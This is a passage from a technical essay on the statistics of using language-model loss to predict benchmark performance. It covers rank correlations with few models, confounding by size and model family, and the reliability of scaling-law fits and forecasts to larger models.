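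Perlitz and colleagues recommend using at least ten models, choosing them at random from the full range available, and reporting agreement separately for wide and narrow groups. Choosing models this way cut the standard deviation of τ from 0.31 to 0.20. Following their other recommendations as well, such as comparing each benchmark with an average of several others, cut it to 0.10. They mention one benchmark whose developers had validated it with six models of only three sizes.

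The exact figures don't carry over to loss. Loss is less noisy than a benchmark score, so τ should be somewhat more stable. But different subsets of a limited pool share many models, so the experiments probably understate how much τ would vary with entirely new models.

The advice is also hard to follow within one model family, because few families have ten sizes. Adding models from other developers would raise the count, but those models differ in more than size. Training more models of intermediate sizes avoids this problem, but the models would be closer together, so ranking them correctly would require a larger test.

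### Finding no correlation

Failing to find a correlation across five models is weak evidence that there isn't one. With five models, the two-sided test for τ can detect a relationship only if loss ranks them perfectly by task performance, and loss can predict performance very well without doing that.

For example, suppose each additional wrong pair makes an order 0.3 times as likely. Loss then gets 86% of pairs right on average, and the expected τ is 0.72. The probability of a perfect ranking of five models is:

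1 / [(1 + q)(1 + q + q²)(1 + q + q² + q³)(1 + q + q² + q³ + q⁴)], with q = 0.3

This equals 27%. (The product in the denominator comes from the same counting argument as before, with each wrong pair contributing a factor of q.) A researcher would miss this strong relationship almost three times out of four. With four models, the researcher would miss it every time, because even a perfect ranking has a p-value of 0.083.

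The probability that a test detects a real relationship is called its power. MRC CBU's *Table of sample sizes required* lists how many observations a two-sided test at the 5% level needs for 90% power:

| True correlation | Kendall | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11 | 11 | under 10 |
| 0.8 | 15 | 15 | 12 |
| 0.7 | 21 | 21 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 44 | 46 | 38 |

Five model sizes are too few to reliably test for a correlation of 0.8 or less. Fisher's interval is also wide with so few models. If r is 0.3 across five models, the interval runs from −0.79 to 0.93, so the result is compatible with a strong relationship in either direction.

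Small studies can also exaggerate the relationships they find. In the example above, a five-model study gets a significant result in the expected direction only when τ is 1, while the average τ is 0.72. If researchers publish only significant results, readers will see perfect rankings and overestimate how well loss predicts performance.

### What to report with only five sizes

Five models can still provide useful evidence if the researcher reports each model's results separately. A table or plot of every model's loss and score contains more information than any correlation coefficient. Each score should come with a standard error and the number of questions it is based on.

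It also helps to report how many pairs loss ordered correctly and to give details of the others. A researcher might write, "Loss correctly predicted the order of nine of the ten pairs (τ = 0.8, exact two-sided p = 0.083). The 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.8 points below the 1-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions, and the standard error of the difference was 2.2 points." The reversal in this invented example could easily be noise, but a 10-point gap would be a real exception worth investigating.

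The best way to improve the evidence depends on what is uncertain. More test questions help when models have similar scores. Retraining some models with new seeds shows whether a reversal would happen again, but it doesn't add model sizes. Testing the same five models on 20 more tasks doesn't add sizes either, though it can show whether one size is consistently out of order.

The conclusion should also be limited to what the researcher tested. The researcher can report that lower loss went with higher accuracy in all five models without a p-value, because this only describes the data. Saying that loss predicts accuracy extends the claim to untested models, and five sizes from one family are weak evidence for that, even when the rank correlation is perfect.

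## What can create or hide a correlation across models?

A correlation across many models can be precise and still misleading. Anything else that differs between the models, such as their size or developer, can create a correlation between loss and scores or hide one. Switching from Pearson r to a rank coefficient doesn't help, because the problem comes from the choice of models.

### Size can drive both measures

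Within one model family, nearly everything changes steadily with size, so a correlation can't separate the effect of loss from that of size. If each larger model has a lower loss and a higher score, loss predicts the order of their scores perfectly, but so do parameter count and training cost.

*Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data* (2025) shows how a correlation across models can mislead. The study used the internal vectors of models from five families to predict how long people take to read words and how their brains respond. On most of the datasets, larger models gave better predictions. Larger models were also better at predicting the next word. That doesn't show that this skill makes a model resemble a human reader, because larger models also have longer vectors, which give a statistical fit more numbers to work with. When the study controlled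 for vector length, the larger models did worse than the smaller ones.

The usual way to remove the effect of a third measure is a partial correlation. To remove size, a researcher fits one line that predicts loss from size and another that predicts scores from size, then correlates what the two lines leave unexplained. If x is loss, y is the score and z is size, the result is:

r_xy·z = (r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) / √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)]

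The rank version converts every measure to ranks first. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses it to remove three measures at once.

O'Neill and colleagues needed this correction in their September 2026 study. Before scoring any fine-tuned models, they tested nine base models on their four customer tasks. Six were Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, and three were Llama models with 1 billion to 8 billion. Flatter models (those with a lower trace) got much better grades, with a correlation of −0.90 between trace and judged quality. But trace also had a correlation of −0.95 with parameter count. After controlling for size, the correlation between trace and quality was only about −0.15.

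For these figures to fit together, size and quality must have a correlation of about 0.93:

(−0.90 + 0.95 × 0.93) / √[(1 − 0.95²)(1 − 0.93²)] = −0.14

The partial correlation of −0.15 is very sensitive to that 0.93. It would be −0.33 with 0.90 and +0.03 with 0.95. With nine models, its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.77 to 0.62. Size could therefore explain all of the −0.90 correlation, but nine models are too few to establish that flatness adds nothing. The fine-tuned grid was a better test because it kept model size fixed, and there flatness predicted quality less well than loss did.

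A partial correlation controlling for size is undefined when size perfectly predicts the rank order of both loss and scores, because the formula gives zero divided by zero. Separating loss from size requires models that break this pattern, such as a small and a large model trained to the same loss.

Controlling for model size is also not always right. If larger models score higher because they have lower loss, controlling for size removes most of the effect under study. A developer who only wants to rank models doesn't need to know why loss predicts performance, but should check that it ranks them better than parameter count, which is easy to look up.

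### Mixing model families

In the same nine models, the correlation between loss and judged quality was negative on every task within each family. Across all nine it was only −0.35, which made loss look like a poor predictor. Llama had lower loss but worse grades on some tasks, and this partly cancelled the trend within the families.

A larger difference between families can reverse the correlation, which is known as Simpson's paradox. Take six invented models from two families:

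| Family | Loss (nats) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1.3 | 50% |
| P | 1.2 | 60% |
| P | 1.1 | 70% |
| Q | 1.0 | 20% |
| Q | 0.9 | 30% |
| Q | 0.8 | 40% |

The correlation r between loss and score is −1 within each family but +0.54 across all six models, so lower loss appears to make models worse. The model with lower loss has the higher score in all six pairs from the same family, but the lower score in all nine pairs from different families. Subtracting each family's average loss and average score from its models' values brings r back to −1.

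The right figure depends on the decision. Loss is reliable for choosing a size of P, but not for choosing between P and Q.

The evidence from within the Llama family is weak because it comes from only three models. If loss and quality were unrelated, ρ across three models would be negative half the time. A negative ρ on all four tasks adds little evidence, because all four results come from the same three models. O'Neill and colleagues themselves call Llama's figure "nearly degenerate". Part of the gap between the families may come from the units. The losses are per token, and Qwen and Llama use different tokenizers, so measuring loss in bits per byte could move the two families closer together or further apart.

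Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, found that pooling real models of different depths reversed the sign of a correlation. They examined about 150 image classifiers from a contest on predicting how well networks perform on new images. One of their measures, Alpha, describes how the eigenvalues of a network's weight matrices are distributed, and in theory lower is better. In one set of 54 networks, lower Alpha went with higher accuracy among networks of the same depth, but with lower accuracy when they pooled all depths.

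Differences between families can also create a correlation. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, tested four measures of how far a model represents different languages in the same way. They compared these measures with how well 21 base models from five families performed in other languages after fine-tuning on English. Two of the measures, ILO and ANC, did well on the usual checks:

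| Check | ILO | ANC |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman ρ, all 21 models | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| ρ with size removed | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| ρ without the mostly English OPT family | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| p, shuffling only within families | 0.014 | 0.40 |

The last check separates the effect of differences between families from any pattern within them. The researchers randomly reassigned the scores among models of the same family 10,000 times, which keeps every difference between families but destroys any pattern within them. In 40% of the shuffles, ANC's correlation was at least as high as the real one, so the real correlation comes mostly from differences between families. For comparing families, the study's effective sample size is closer to five than to 21, as Holmström and colleagues point out. ANC might still be related to performance within families, but the study has too few models to show it.

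The same test would also work for loss, and it can combine evidence from small families. Six Qwen models and three Llama models can be ordered within their families in 720 × 6 = 4,320 ways. If loss ranked both families perfectly, the one-sided p-value would be 1/4,320, or about 0.0002, compared with 1/6, or about 0.17, for the three Llama models alone.

### Models that are too alike

Range restriction is the weakening of a correlation because the models compared are too alike. Suppose scores rise by 40 points for each nat that loss falls, and individual models typically land 3 points above or below that line. If s is the standard deviation of the models' losses, then with the sign of loss reversed:

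r = 40s / √[(40s)² + 3²]

| Standard deviation of loss (nats) | r | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.97 | 3 points |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 3 points |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 3 points |
| 0.025 | 0.32 | 3 points |

The relationship between loss and scores is identical in every row. A researcher with only the last set of models might conclude that loss is nearly useless. One with only the first set might trust it too much, since even there loss would correctly order two models 0.05 nats apart only about 68% of the time. The typical prediction error in points is therefore better than r for comparing studies. Lourie and colleagues attributed the missing trend on BoolQ in one set of results to a narrow range of losses.

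A narrow range of scores causes the same problem. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 language models as judges of other models' answers. The judges' agreement with the reference verdicts, corrected for chance, varied by only 13.5 points on MT-Bench, compared with 60.4 on JudgeBench. Small differences on MT-Bench therefore changed a judge's rank by many places. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and 19th on JudgeBench. The narrow range only partly explains this gap, because MT-Bench tests agreement with people's preferences and JudgeBench tests objective correctness.

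Removing a few models can greatly change the range. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026) asked 17 models 236 questions about literature and language, and people graded the answers. Parameter count correlated with the average grade (ρ = 0.68, p = 0.003). Without the three proprietary models, none of the correlations with size was significant. Those three presumably have the most parameters, so removing them would narrow the range. But their developers don't publish their sizes, so the study used estimates, which may have created some of the original correlation. Size could still matter among the other 14 models, since a correlation across that few models needs a ρ of about 0.54 to be significant at the 5% level.

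A researcher can plan for this by including both similar and very different models. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) chose 15 models this way, including a similar pair (Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B) and a very different pair (Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-5.6-Sol). It followed the advice of Perlitz and colleagues to use at least ten models. Even with 15, the standard error is about 0.27 if the true correlation is near zero. Such a wide selection also mixes model families, so a study of loss would need to report results within families as well.

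### Counting one model several times

Developers can save hundreds of checkpoints from a single training run and report a correlation over all of them. But loss falls during the run, so anything else that changes steadily will correlate with it. For example, scores might rise late in training because the learning rate is falling, and they would still correlate with loss.

Neighboring checkpoints are also nearly the same model. If both measures fluctuate around a steady level, n checkpoints carry roughly as much information about their correlation as this many independent points:

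n · (1 − ab) / (1 + ab)

Here a is the correlation between one checkpoint's loss and the next one's, and b is the same correlation for scores. If both are 0.95, 100 checkpoints are worth about five independent points. In a real run, loss and scores also follow a trend, so the checkpoints are worth even fewer. Checkpoints from one run, however many there are, can't show what would happen in another.

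Several runs of one base model cause a similar problem. If n runs come from n/m models, with m runs each, the number of independent points is roughly n / [1 + (m − 1)ab], where a and b are now the correlations between runs of the same model. With five models, three runs each, and a and b both 0.7, the 15 runs are equivalent to about 7.6 independent points. O'Neill and Kirkby's study of clinical notes had this design, but its values of a and b are unknown.

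Checkpoints are useful for tracing how scores change with loss within a run and for checking whether several runs follow the same curve, as Du and colleagues did. When calculating a p-value or confidence interval, it is safer to treat each run or base model as a single unit, for example by shuffling or resampling whole models.

### Runs that vary in several settings

Pooling runs with different training settings can make loss look like a good guide to every setting when it is a good guide to only one. In this invented example, a developer trains three sizes at two learning rates and then fine-tunes each model:

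| Size | Learning rate | Loss (nats) | Score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | low | 3.00 | 40% |
| Small | high | 3.05 | 42% |
| Medium | low | 2.70 | 50% |
| Medium | high | 2.75 | 52% |
| Large | low | 2.40 | 60% |
| Large | high | 2.45 | 62% |

Ranking the models by loss puts 12 of the 15 pairs in the right order, so τ is 0.6 (with the sign of loss reversed) and decision accuracy is 80%. But all three mistakes are between models of the same size with different learning rates, so a developer who used loss to choose a learning rate would be wrong every time. Zeng and colleagues found reversals of this kind in real models.

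Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, proposed a way to detect this. They trained more than 10,000 image classifiers, varying seven settings, including depth, width, learning rate and batch size. They tested more than 40 measures that might predict the generalization gap, which is how much worse a network does on new images than on its training images.

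For their "granulated" version of Kendall τ, they calculate τ within small groups of models that differ in only one setting. They average τ over all the groups for that setting, then over the settings. In the example above, τ is 1 for size and −1 for learning rate, so the granulated coefficient is 0.

Jiang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hypothetical measure that reflects only a network's depth and is random among networks of equal depth. On their models, it would have an ordinary τ of 0.362 but a granulated τ of 0.11. The granulated τ is an average over seven settings, so if the measure scores zero on the other six, its τ for depth is about 0.77. The τ values for each setting are more useful to a developer than the average because they show which decisions the measure can support.

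"Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them" describes the granulated coefficient as only a small step toward finding causes. Even when only one setting changes, that setting could affect the measure and the generalization gap separately. O'Neill and colleagues varied learning rate and batch size together in their grid of fine-tuned models, so their correlations don't show whether loss is equally good for choosing each one.

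### Do past gains predict future gains?

Another common approach is to check whether tasks that improve a lot from a small model to a medium one also improve a lot from the medium model to a large one. *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, did this with published results for DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla and Google's PaLM.

On both BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks, and the subjects of MMLU, gains from a small Gopher model to the 7-billion-parameter one were almost uncorrelated with gains from 7 billion to 280 billion parameters. The result was the same for gains from Gopher to Chinchilla. For PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, the R² between successive gains was 0.04. The author concluded that recent improvement on a task has "exactly zero predictive power" for the next improvement.

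Zero is the wrong baseline for this test, however. Let S, M and L be the small, medium and large models' scores on a task, and suppose the scores are pure noise, independent and with variance σ². The two gains are M − S and L − M, and each has a variance of 2σ². The only score they share is M, which counts positively in the first gain and negatively in the second, so their covariance is −σ². The correlation is therefore:

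−σ² / 2σ² = −0.5

If the medium model happens to do well on a task, the gain from the small model to the medium one looks too large, and the gain from the medium model to the large one looks too small. The derivation of this effect doesn't assume that anyone selected tasks with large early gains, although one forum reply suggested that the effect occurs only with such selection.

Now suppose the true gains also vary between tasks, with variance v at each step and correlation c between the two steps. The observed correlation becomes:

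(c · v − σ²) / (v + 2σ²)

If the standard deviation is 6 points for true gains and 3 points for noise, the observed correlation is zero when the true gains have a correlation, c, of 0.25. Even if the true gains matched perfectly, the observed correlation would be only 0.5. Noise of this size is realistic, since many MMLU subjects have only about 100 questions, which gives their scores a standard error of up to 5 points.

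The author knew that noise pushes the correlation below zero, and argued from this that noise couldn't explain the results. Another reply pointed out that a correlation near zero then suggests that past gains carry some information, enough to offset the noise. The two effects don't have to cancel exactly every time, which the author thought unlikely, because with about 60 tasks an observed correlation of zero has a 95% interval of roughly −0.25 to 0.25. Several of the tests also reused the same models or tasks, so they weren't independent.

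The one clearly negative correlation fits this explanation. When a commenter used the smallest Gopher models to predict gains up to 7 billion parameters, tasks with larger early gains tended to have smaller later ones. The smallest models mostly guess on these tests, so their scores are almost entirely noise.

Other replies objected to the sample. One argued that 62 tasks scored on the same models amount to "n = 1", because scoring more tasks doesn't show whether another set of models would behave the same way. Counting checkpoints as separate data points has the same problem.

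Several people suggested that each task follows its own S-shaped curve, flat at first, then steep, then flat again. If the steep part is short, it pushes the overall correlation below zero, because a task that has already jumped can't jump again. For example, if a third of tasks jump in the first step, a third in the second and a third in neither, and all the jumps are the same size, the correlation is −0.5 even without noise. One person worked through the possible combinations and argued that short jumps should make the correlations average out near zero, but averaging the correlations within groups of tasks ignores the differences between groups, as in Simpson's paradox. Long, gradual rises push the correlation up, so a mixture of fast and slow tasks could produce a result near zero. Such a result doesn't show that the individual curves are unpredictable.

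Predicting scores directly avoids the shared middle score. One reply tried this on MMLU and found that three smaller models' scores explained only 8% of the variation in the large model's scores across subjects. The smaller models scored close to chance, so their scores contained little information. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023) got much better results on BIG-bench, with a typical error below 5 percentage points. But that study split its results into training and test sets at random, so the predictor could learn from other models' scores on the same task, including those of larger models. Predicting a missing score this way is easier than predicting the scores of a model that nobody has trained yet.

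Researchers who want to compare gains can split each task's questions in half, then measure the gain from the small to the medium model on one half and the gain from the medium to the large model on the other. This removes the correlation between the two gains that comes from which questions happen to be in the test, but not the correlation that comes from chance variation in training the medium model, which affects its scores on both halves.

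## Can small models settle a choice for a larger one?

Carefully tuned small models can often show which of two options will work better in a model several times their size. They are a poor guide to models hundreds of times larger, because curves that fit the small models equally well can give very different forecasts at that scale. Developers comparing two model designs on the same training data can mostly rely on loss, but when they compare two sets of training data they need to measure task performance, because models trained on different data can have the same loss and different abilities.

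### Choosing a design

*Small-Scale Experiments* trained more than 3,800 models with 4 million to 268 million parameters on educational web pages. It chose seven settings at random for each run, including the learning rate and batch size. For every model size and length of training, it kept the lowest validation loss any combination of settings reached. It then fitted Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to these losses for the four smallest sizes, from 4 million to 34 million parameters, and checked the formula's predictions for 268 million.

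The number of combinations they tried at each size made the biggest difference. With 4, no scaling law was visible, and with 16 the losses were still too scattered to fit one reliably. With 64, a law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it became accurate. How they counted parameters, which earlier researchers had argued about, hardly mattered.

Small models need more tuning because good settings are rarer. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. With four random combinations, the chance that at least one comes that close is 28% for the smaller model (1 − 0.921⁴) and 73% for the larger one. The smaller model needs 16 tries to reach 73%.

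Too little tuning therefore tends to raise the measured loss of small models more than that of large ones, which makes the fitted curve too steep. In this invented example, the best possible loss falls by 10% each time the model gets four times larger:

| Parameters | Best possible loss | Loss after little tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 4.00 | 4.40 |
| 16 million | 3.60 | 3.75 |
| 64 million | 3.24 | 3.24 |
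| 256 million | 2.92 | 2.77 (forecast) |

A power law fitted to the three poorly tuned losses predicts a loss of 2.77 for the largest model, which is lower than that model can reach. Chance adds further error, because with only a few tries per size, some sizes get good settings and others don't.

This may explain why other researchers have distrusted very small models. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that many omit details needed to reproduce them. It also varied the fitting choices on real models and found that the results were sensitive to those choices. According to *Small-Scale Experiments*, the survey described laws based on models with 100 million parameters or fewer as unreliable. The newer results suggest that much of this unreliability comes from tuning rather than size itself, though they cover one dataset and an eightfold extrapolation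 in size.

### When the forecast depends on the irreducible loss

Even well-tuned small models don't determine the whole curve. The forecast loss for a very large model is close to the irreducible loss, but small models have losses far above it, so they provide little information about it. When the researchers fitted separate laws to different samples of runs, with 128 runs per sample at each of the four smallest sizes, the laws gave similar predictions near the data but widely different estimates of the irreducible loss.

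The next table compares two invented curves. The first is 1.5 + 2.5/x^0.2 and the second is 2.0 + 2.0/x^0.266, where x is model size divided by 4 million.

| Parameters | Curve with irreducible loss 1.5 | Curve with irreducible loss 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 8 million | 3.68 | 3.66 |
| 16 million | 3.39 | 3.38 |
| 32 million | 3.15 | 3.15 |
| 256 million | 2.59 | 2.66 |
| 10 billion | 2.02 | 2.25 |
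| 1 trillion | 1.71 | 2.07 |

The curves differ by at most about 0.014 nats at the sizes of the four small models, so a little noise could make either one fit better. At 10 billion parameters they differ by 0.23 nats. If a developer comparing two designs fitted one curve to each, one design would look much better at large sizes even though the small models had performed almost identically.

The researchers ran into this problem when they compared two places to put a transformer's normalization layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network. The original transformer normalizes after adding each block's output to its input (post-norm), while most current models normalize before the block (pre-norm). The field took nearly three years to settle on pre-norm, and the researchers wanted to see whether small experiments could have given the answer sooner. They fitted a scaling law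 for each design to models with 4 million and 34 million parameters and tested it at 134 million. By their estimates of relative compute, all these runs together took about as much as five runs of a 1-billion-parameter model.

Pre-norm scaled better over the sizes tested and was easier to tune. At larger sizes, post-norm would eventually overtake it if each design had its own irreducible loss, but pre-norm would stay ahead if both had the same one. Fits under the two assumptions predicted the held-out 134-million-parameter models about equally well, so that test could not show which assumption was right.

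A shared irreducible loss is plausible because, if it reflects how unpredictable the text is, it shouldn't depend on where the normalization layers are. But a fitted irreducible loss is only the level at which a particular formula flattens out, and two designs may not approach the same level at sizes anyone can train. The researchers chose pre-norm, mainly because of the comparison at sizes near the data and the difficulty of tuning post-norm. That seems sensible, but they already knew which design the field had settled on, so this was an easier test than choosing between two new designs.

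Their method also assumes that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities. They checked this on several easy tasks, and both designs followed the same curve from loss to accuracy. This assumption would have failed for the Funnel and convolutional models that Tay and colleagues tested, which did worse after fine-tuning than a standard transformer with the same loss. A developer with an unusual design should therefore run the same check before choosing it by loss.

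### Choosing training data

Magnusson and colleagues tested how well small models can choose training data. They trained models on each of 25 datasets, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with 100 training tokens per parameter. The datasets included well-known web collections, filtered versions of them and mixtures. To determine which datasets were better, they trained three 1-billion-parameter models on each and averaged their accuracy on ten multiple-choice tasks.

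Ranking the datasets by the accuracy of 150-million-parameter models put about 80% of pairs in the right order. Each small model took only about 2% of the compute of a large one, because compute grows with the square of model size when the number of tokens per parameter is fixed. But about 60 of the 300 pairs among the 25 datasets were in the wrong order, and the percentage doesn't show how much those mistakes matter. Confusing two nearly equal datasets does little harm, and several of the 25 were variants of each other.

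Decision accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of compute, but the amount of compute needed varied greatly between tasks. Very small models could rank datasets for ARC-Easy using about a hundred-thousandth of the compute of the large models. For HellaSwag, more compute made no difference up to a certain point, after which decisions steadily improved. For BoolQ, only partly trained copies of the 1-billion-parameter models themselves gave useful decisions.

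Replacing the small models' accuracy with the average probability they gave to the correct answers often helped. This measure gave decision accuracy above 80% on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two sets of programming problems, with just 0.01% of the large models' compute. At 100 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with about 10 million parameters. Accuracy became the better guide once the small models' compute was within about a factor of ten of the target's. This fits Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation that accuracy also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers, and very small models give little useful information about those. Patel and colleagues later ranked the same datasets with even less compute, using their statistics on expert solutions.

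Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting a curve to each dataset's results at several model sizes and extrapolating it to 1 billion parameters. None gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the datasets at one small size. In principle, a fitted curve has an advantage because it can predict that one dataset will overtake another as models grow. The observed curves often crossed, though real crossings were hard to tell from noise. Extrapolating presumably added about as much error as it removed.

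These results come from models with at most 1 billion parameters, all trained at one ratio of tokens to parameters. Rankings often held when model size increased sevenfold, but the increase from a small experiment to a frontier model is much larger.

### Signal and noise

Some benchmarks are better than others for making these choices. Heineman and colleagues explain much of the difference with a signal-to-noise ratio:

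ratio = [(highest score − lowest score) / mean score] / [s / mean score]

The first part is the signal, measured across models trained with similar compute. In the second part, s is the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints. If 25 small models score between 30% and 40%, and each model's score fluctuates by about 1 point near the end of training, the ratio is about 10.

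The researchers used small models with 60 million to 750 million parameters to rank the same 25 datasets for 1-billion-parameter models. Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, so it accounted for about 63% of the variation. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted decision accuracy well. The results for every benchmark came from the same collection of datasets, so the correlation could differ for another collection.

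The signal uses only the highest and lowest scores, so one unusually bad dataset could raise the ratio without making the others easier to rank. The researchers compared this measure of spread with 20 others, including the variance, and found that it had the highest correlation with decision accuracy. It is still worth checking whether a high ratio comes from a single model.

Checkpoints only capture fluctuations within a run, so the researchers trained 20 more 1-billion-parameter models, ten with different starting parameters and ten with the data in a different order. Benchmarks that fluctuated more between checkpoints also varied more between these runs, with R² values of 0.82 and 0.86. A developer can therefore roughly estimate the noise from one run instead of training ten models.

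Using task loss, in bits per byte, instead of the usual score raised the ratio on most benchmarks. The next table shows the ratio for 1-billion-parameter models and how often 150-million-parameter models ranked two datasets correctly. Minerva MATH is a set of math problems that require written solutions.

| Task | Ratio, usual score | Ratio, task loss | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, task loss |
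|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89% | 92% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74% | 95% |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73% | 73% |
| HumanEval | 6.1 | 25.1 | 74% | 96% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51% | 90% |

In the last column, the 90% for Minerva MATH means that the small models' task loss predicted the large models' task loss, not which large model would solve more problems, because Heineman and colleagues define decision accuracy by the same measure at both sizes. Magnusson and colleagues used small models' answer probabilities to predict large models' accuracy. Decision accuracy reached about 80% for programming but stayed close to chance for mathematics. When they ranked the large models by answer probability instead, it rose above 80% for mathematics too. For mathematics, then, a developer can use models this small to find out which dataset makes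 correct solutions more probable, but not which one leads to more correct answers.

Dropping noisy questions can also help. Using only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios improved decision accuracy by 2.6 percentage points over using all 57. Heineman and colleagues suspect that a low ratio can also be a sign of poorly written questions, because 10 of the 20 subjects with the most labeling errors were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This is weak evidence, since about 7 would be expected by chance.

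Noise also limits how accurately scores can be forecast. Across 30 tasks, the error in forecasting a 13-billion-parameter model's score correlated at 0.65 with how much that score fluctuated near the end of training. If a score varies by 2 points from one checkpoint to the next, a forecast accurate to within half a point was partly lucky.

### Fitting a curve to five or six sizes

A common formula for how loss falls with model size has three constants:

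L(N) = L∞ + A / N^α

Here L∞ is the irreducible loss, A sets how far small models are above it, and α determines how quickly the gap closes. With three constants, the curve can pass exactly through almost any three points that fall and level off, so a perfect fit to three sizes is no evidence that the formula is right. Five sizes leave only two degrees of freedom for checking the fit, and six leave three.

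O'Neill and colleagues fitted this formula to six sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, after fine-tuning each on their four customer tasks. For LoRA on the leasing task, the curve typically differed from the measured losses by only 0.005 nats. Yet the 95% intervals were wide, from 0.14 to 0.70 for α and from 0.12 to 0.37 nats for L∞. Doubling the model's size removes 9% of the loss above L∞ if α is 0.14, and 38% if α is 0.70.

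Even those wide intervals are rough. The researchers calculated them by resampling the six sizes, and about a quarter of such samples contain three or fewer different sizes, too few to test a three-constant curve. Tuning mattered here too, since α for full fine-tuning on the support task fell from 0.51 to 0.33 when they used the best learning rate for each size instead of one rate for all. The researchers put the safe minimum at about five sizes, and they consider the direction of their trends more reliable than the constants.

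More data points don't necessarily solve the problem. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data behind Hoffmann and colleagues' formula from published plots and found that the formula did not fit the data well. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the constants they published. Rounding matters because the exponents apply to huge numbers. For a model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, changing the data exponent of 0.28 by 0.005 changes the predicted loss by about 0.02 nats. The original confidence intervals were also far too narrow. They would have required more than 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues had probably done fewer than 500.

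The main practical conclusion still held after the correction. Hoffmann and colleagues had used two other methods to work out how to divide compute between model size and data, and the corrected fit agreed with both. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that the advice held up under changes to the analysis. A fit can therefore give a sound answer about how to divide a compute budget even if its constants are wrong.

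Forecasts far beyond the data are less reliable. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) used the standard procedure to fit the five-constant formula to four published sets of training runs. They then searched for other constants that fitted at least as well, and extrapolated all the curves to 300 times the largest amount of compute in each set. The curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set.

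These factors are large because loss curves are nearly flat at large sizes, so a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. In the earlier invented table, the second curve reaches a loss of 2.25 at 10 billion parameters, and the first reaches it at about 1.7 billion. That is a sixfold difference in size and, with a fixed number of tokens per parameter, about a 36-fold difference in compute.

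Part of the disagreement came from poor fitting, since the standard procedure had missed the best possible fit by 2% to 180% on the measure it is meant to minimize. Better fitting would not remove all of it, though. On an artificial dataset, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves that were both provably within 1% of the best fit, but their compute predictions differed by a factor of 75. They propose an algorithm that finds the full range of forecasts from all such curves, which shows when the data are consistent with very different forecasts. The range isn't a confidence interval, because it doesn't give the probability of each forecast or account for how the losses would change if the runs were repeated.

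### Testing a forecast on a larger model

The best check is to fit a scaling law to the smaller models, predict the largest model's result and compare the prediction with the actual result. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, did this for the loss of the largest model in each of more than 40 families, using 485 models and fitting over 1,000 scaling laws. The best laws typically had an error of about 4%, compared with an average of 18% from assuming that the largest model would be no better than the best of the small ones.

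Whether a 4% error is small enough depends on the choice. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues puts Gopher and Chinchilla only about 3% apart in loss, yet Chinchilla scored more than 7 points higher on MMLU. A developer with a typical scaling law could not be confident of predicting which of two such models would have the lower loss, although some of the error might cancel out if both forecasts were based on models of the same sizes. Repeating a run with a different random seed can change the loss by up to 3.5%, so a much smaller error would be partly luck.

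The distance of the extrapolation also matters. Choshen and colleagues took the constants for model size from an earlier study so that they needed fewer models from the new family. For OLMo, they predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 1% from 1-billion-parameter checkpoints. For Meta's OPT family, they predicted the loss at 175 billion parameters, with an error of 15% when extrapolating from 30 billion, 25% from 13 billion and 37% from 8.7 billion. Success at eight times the largest size in the fit is little evidence about success at 300 times, so a report of a successful test should include the ratio of the held-out size to the largest size in the fit.

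Researchers also need to make their earlier decisions without using the held-out model. *Small-Scale Experiments* used models with 67 million and 134 million parameters to make choices during the project and saved the 268-million-parameter models for the final evaluation. If the researchers had used the largest models for both, they could have kept changing the method until it happened to predict those models' results well.

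For the same reason, researchers should write down the forecast before anyone trains or tests the large model, as OpenAI did for GPT-4 on HumanEval. The record should include the validation text, the task, the formula, the models in the fit and the size of error that would count as a failure. If the large model's results are already public, researchers can at least fix the method in advance. Otherwise, because so many curves fit the small models almost equally well, they can easily find one that also passes through the large model's score.

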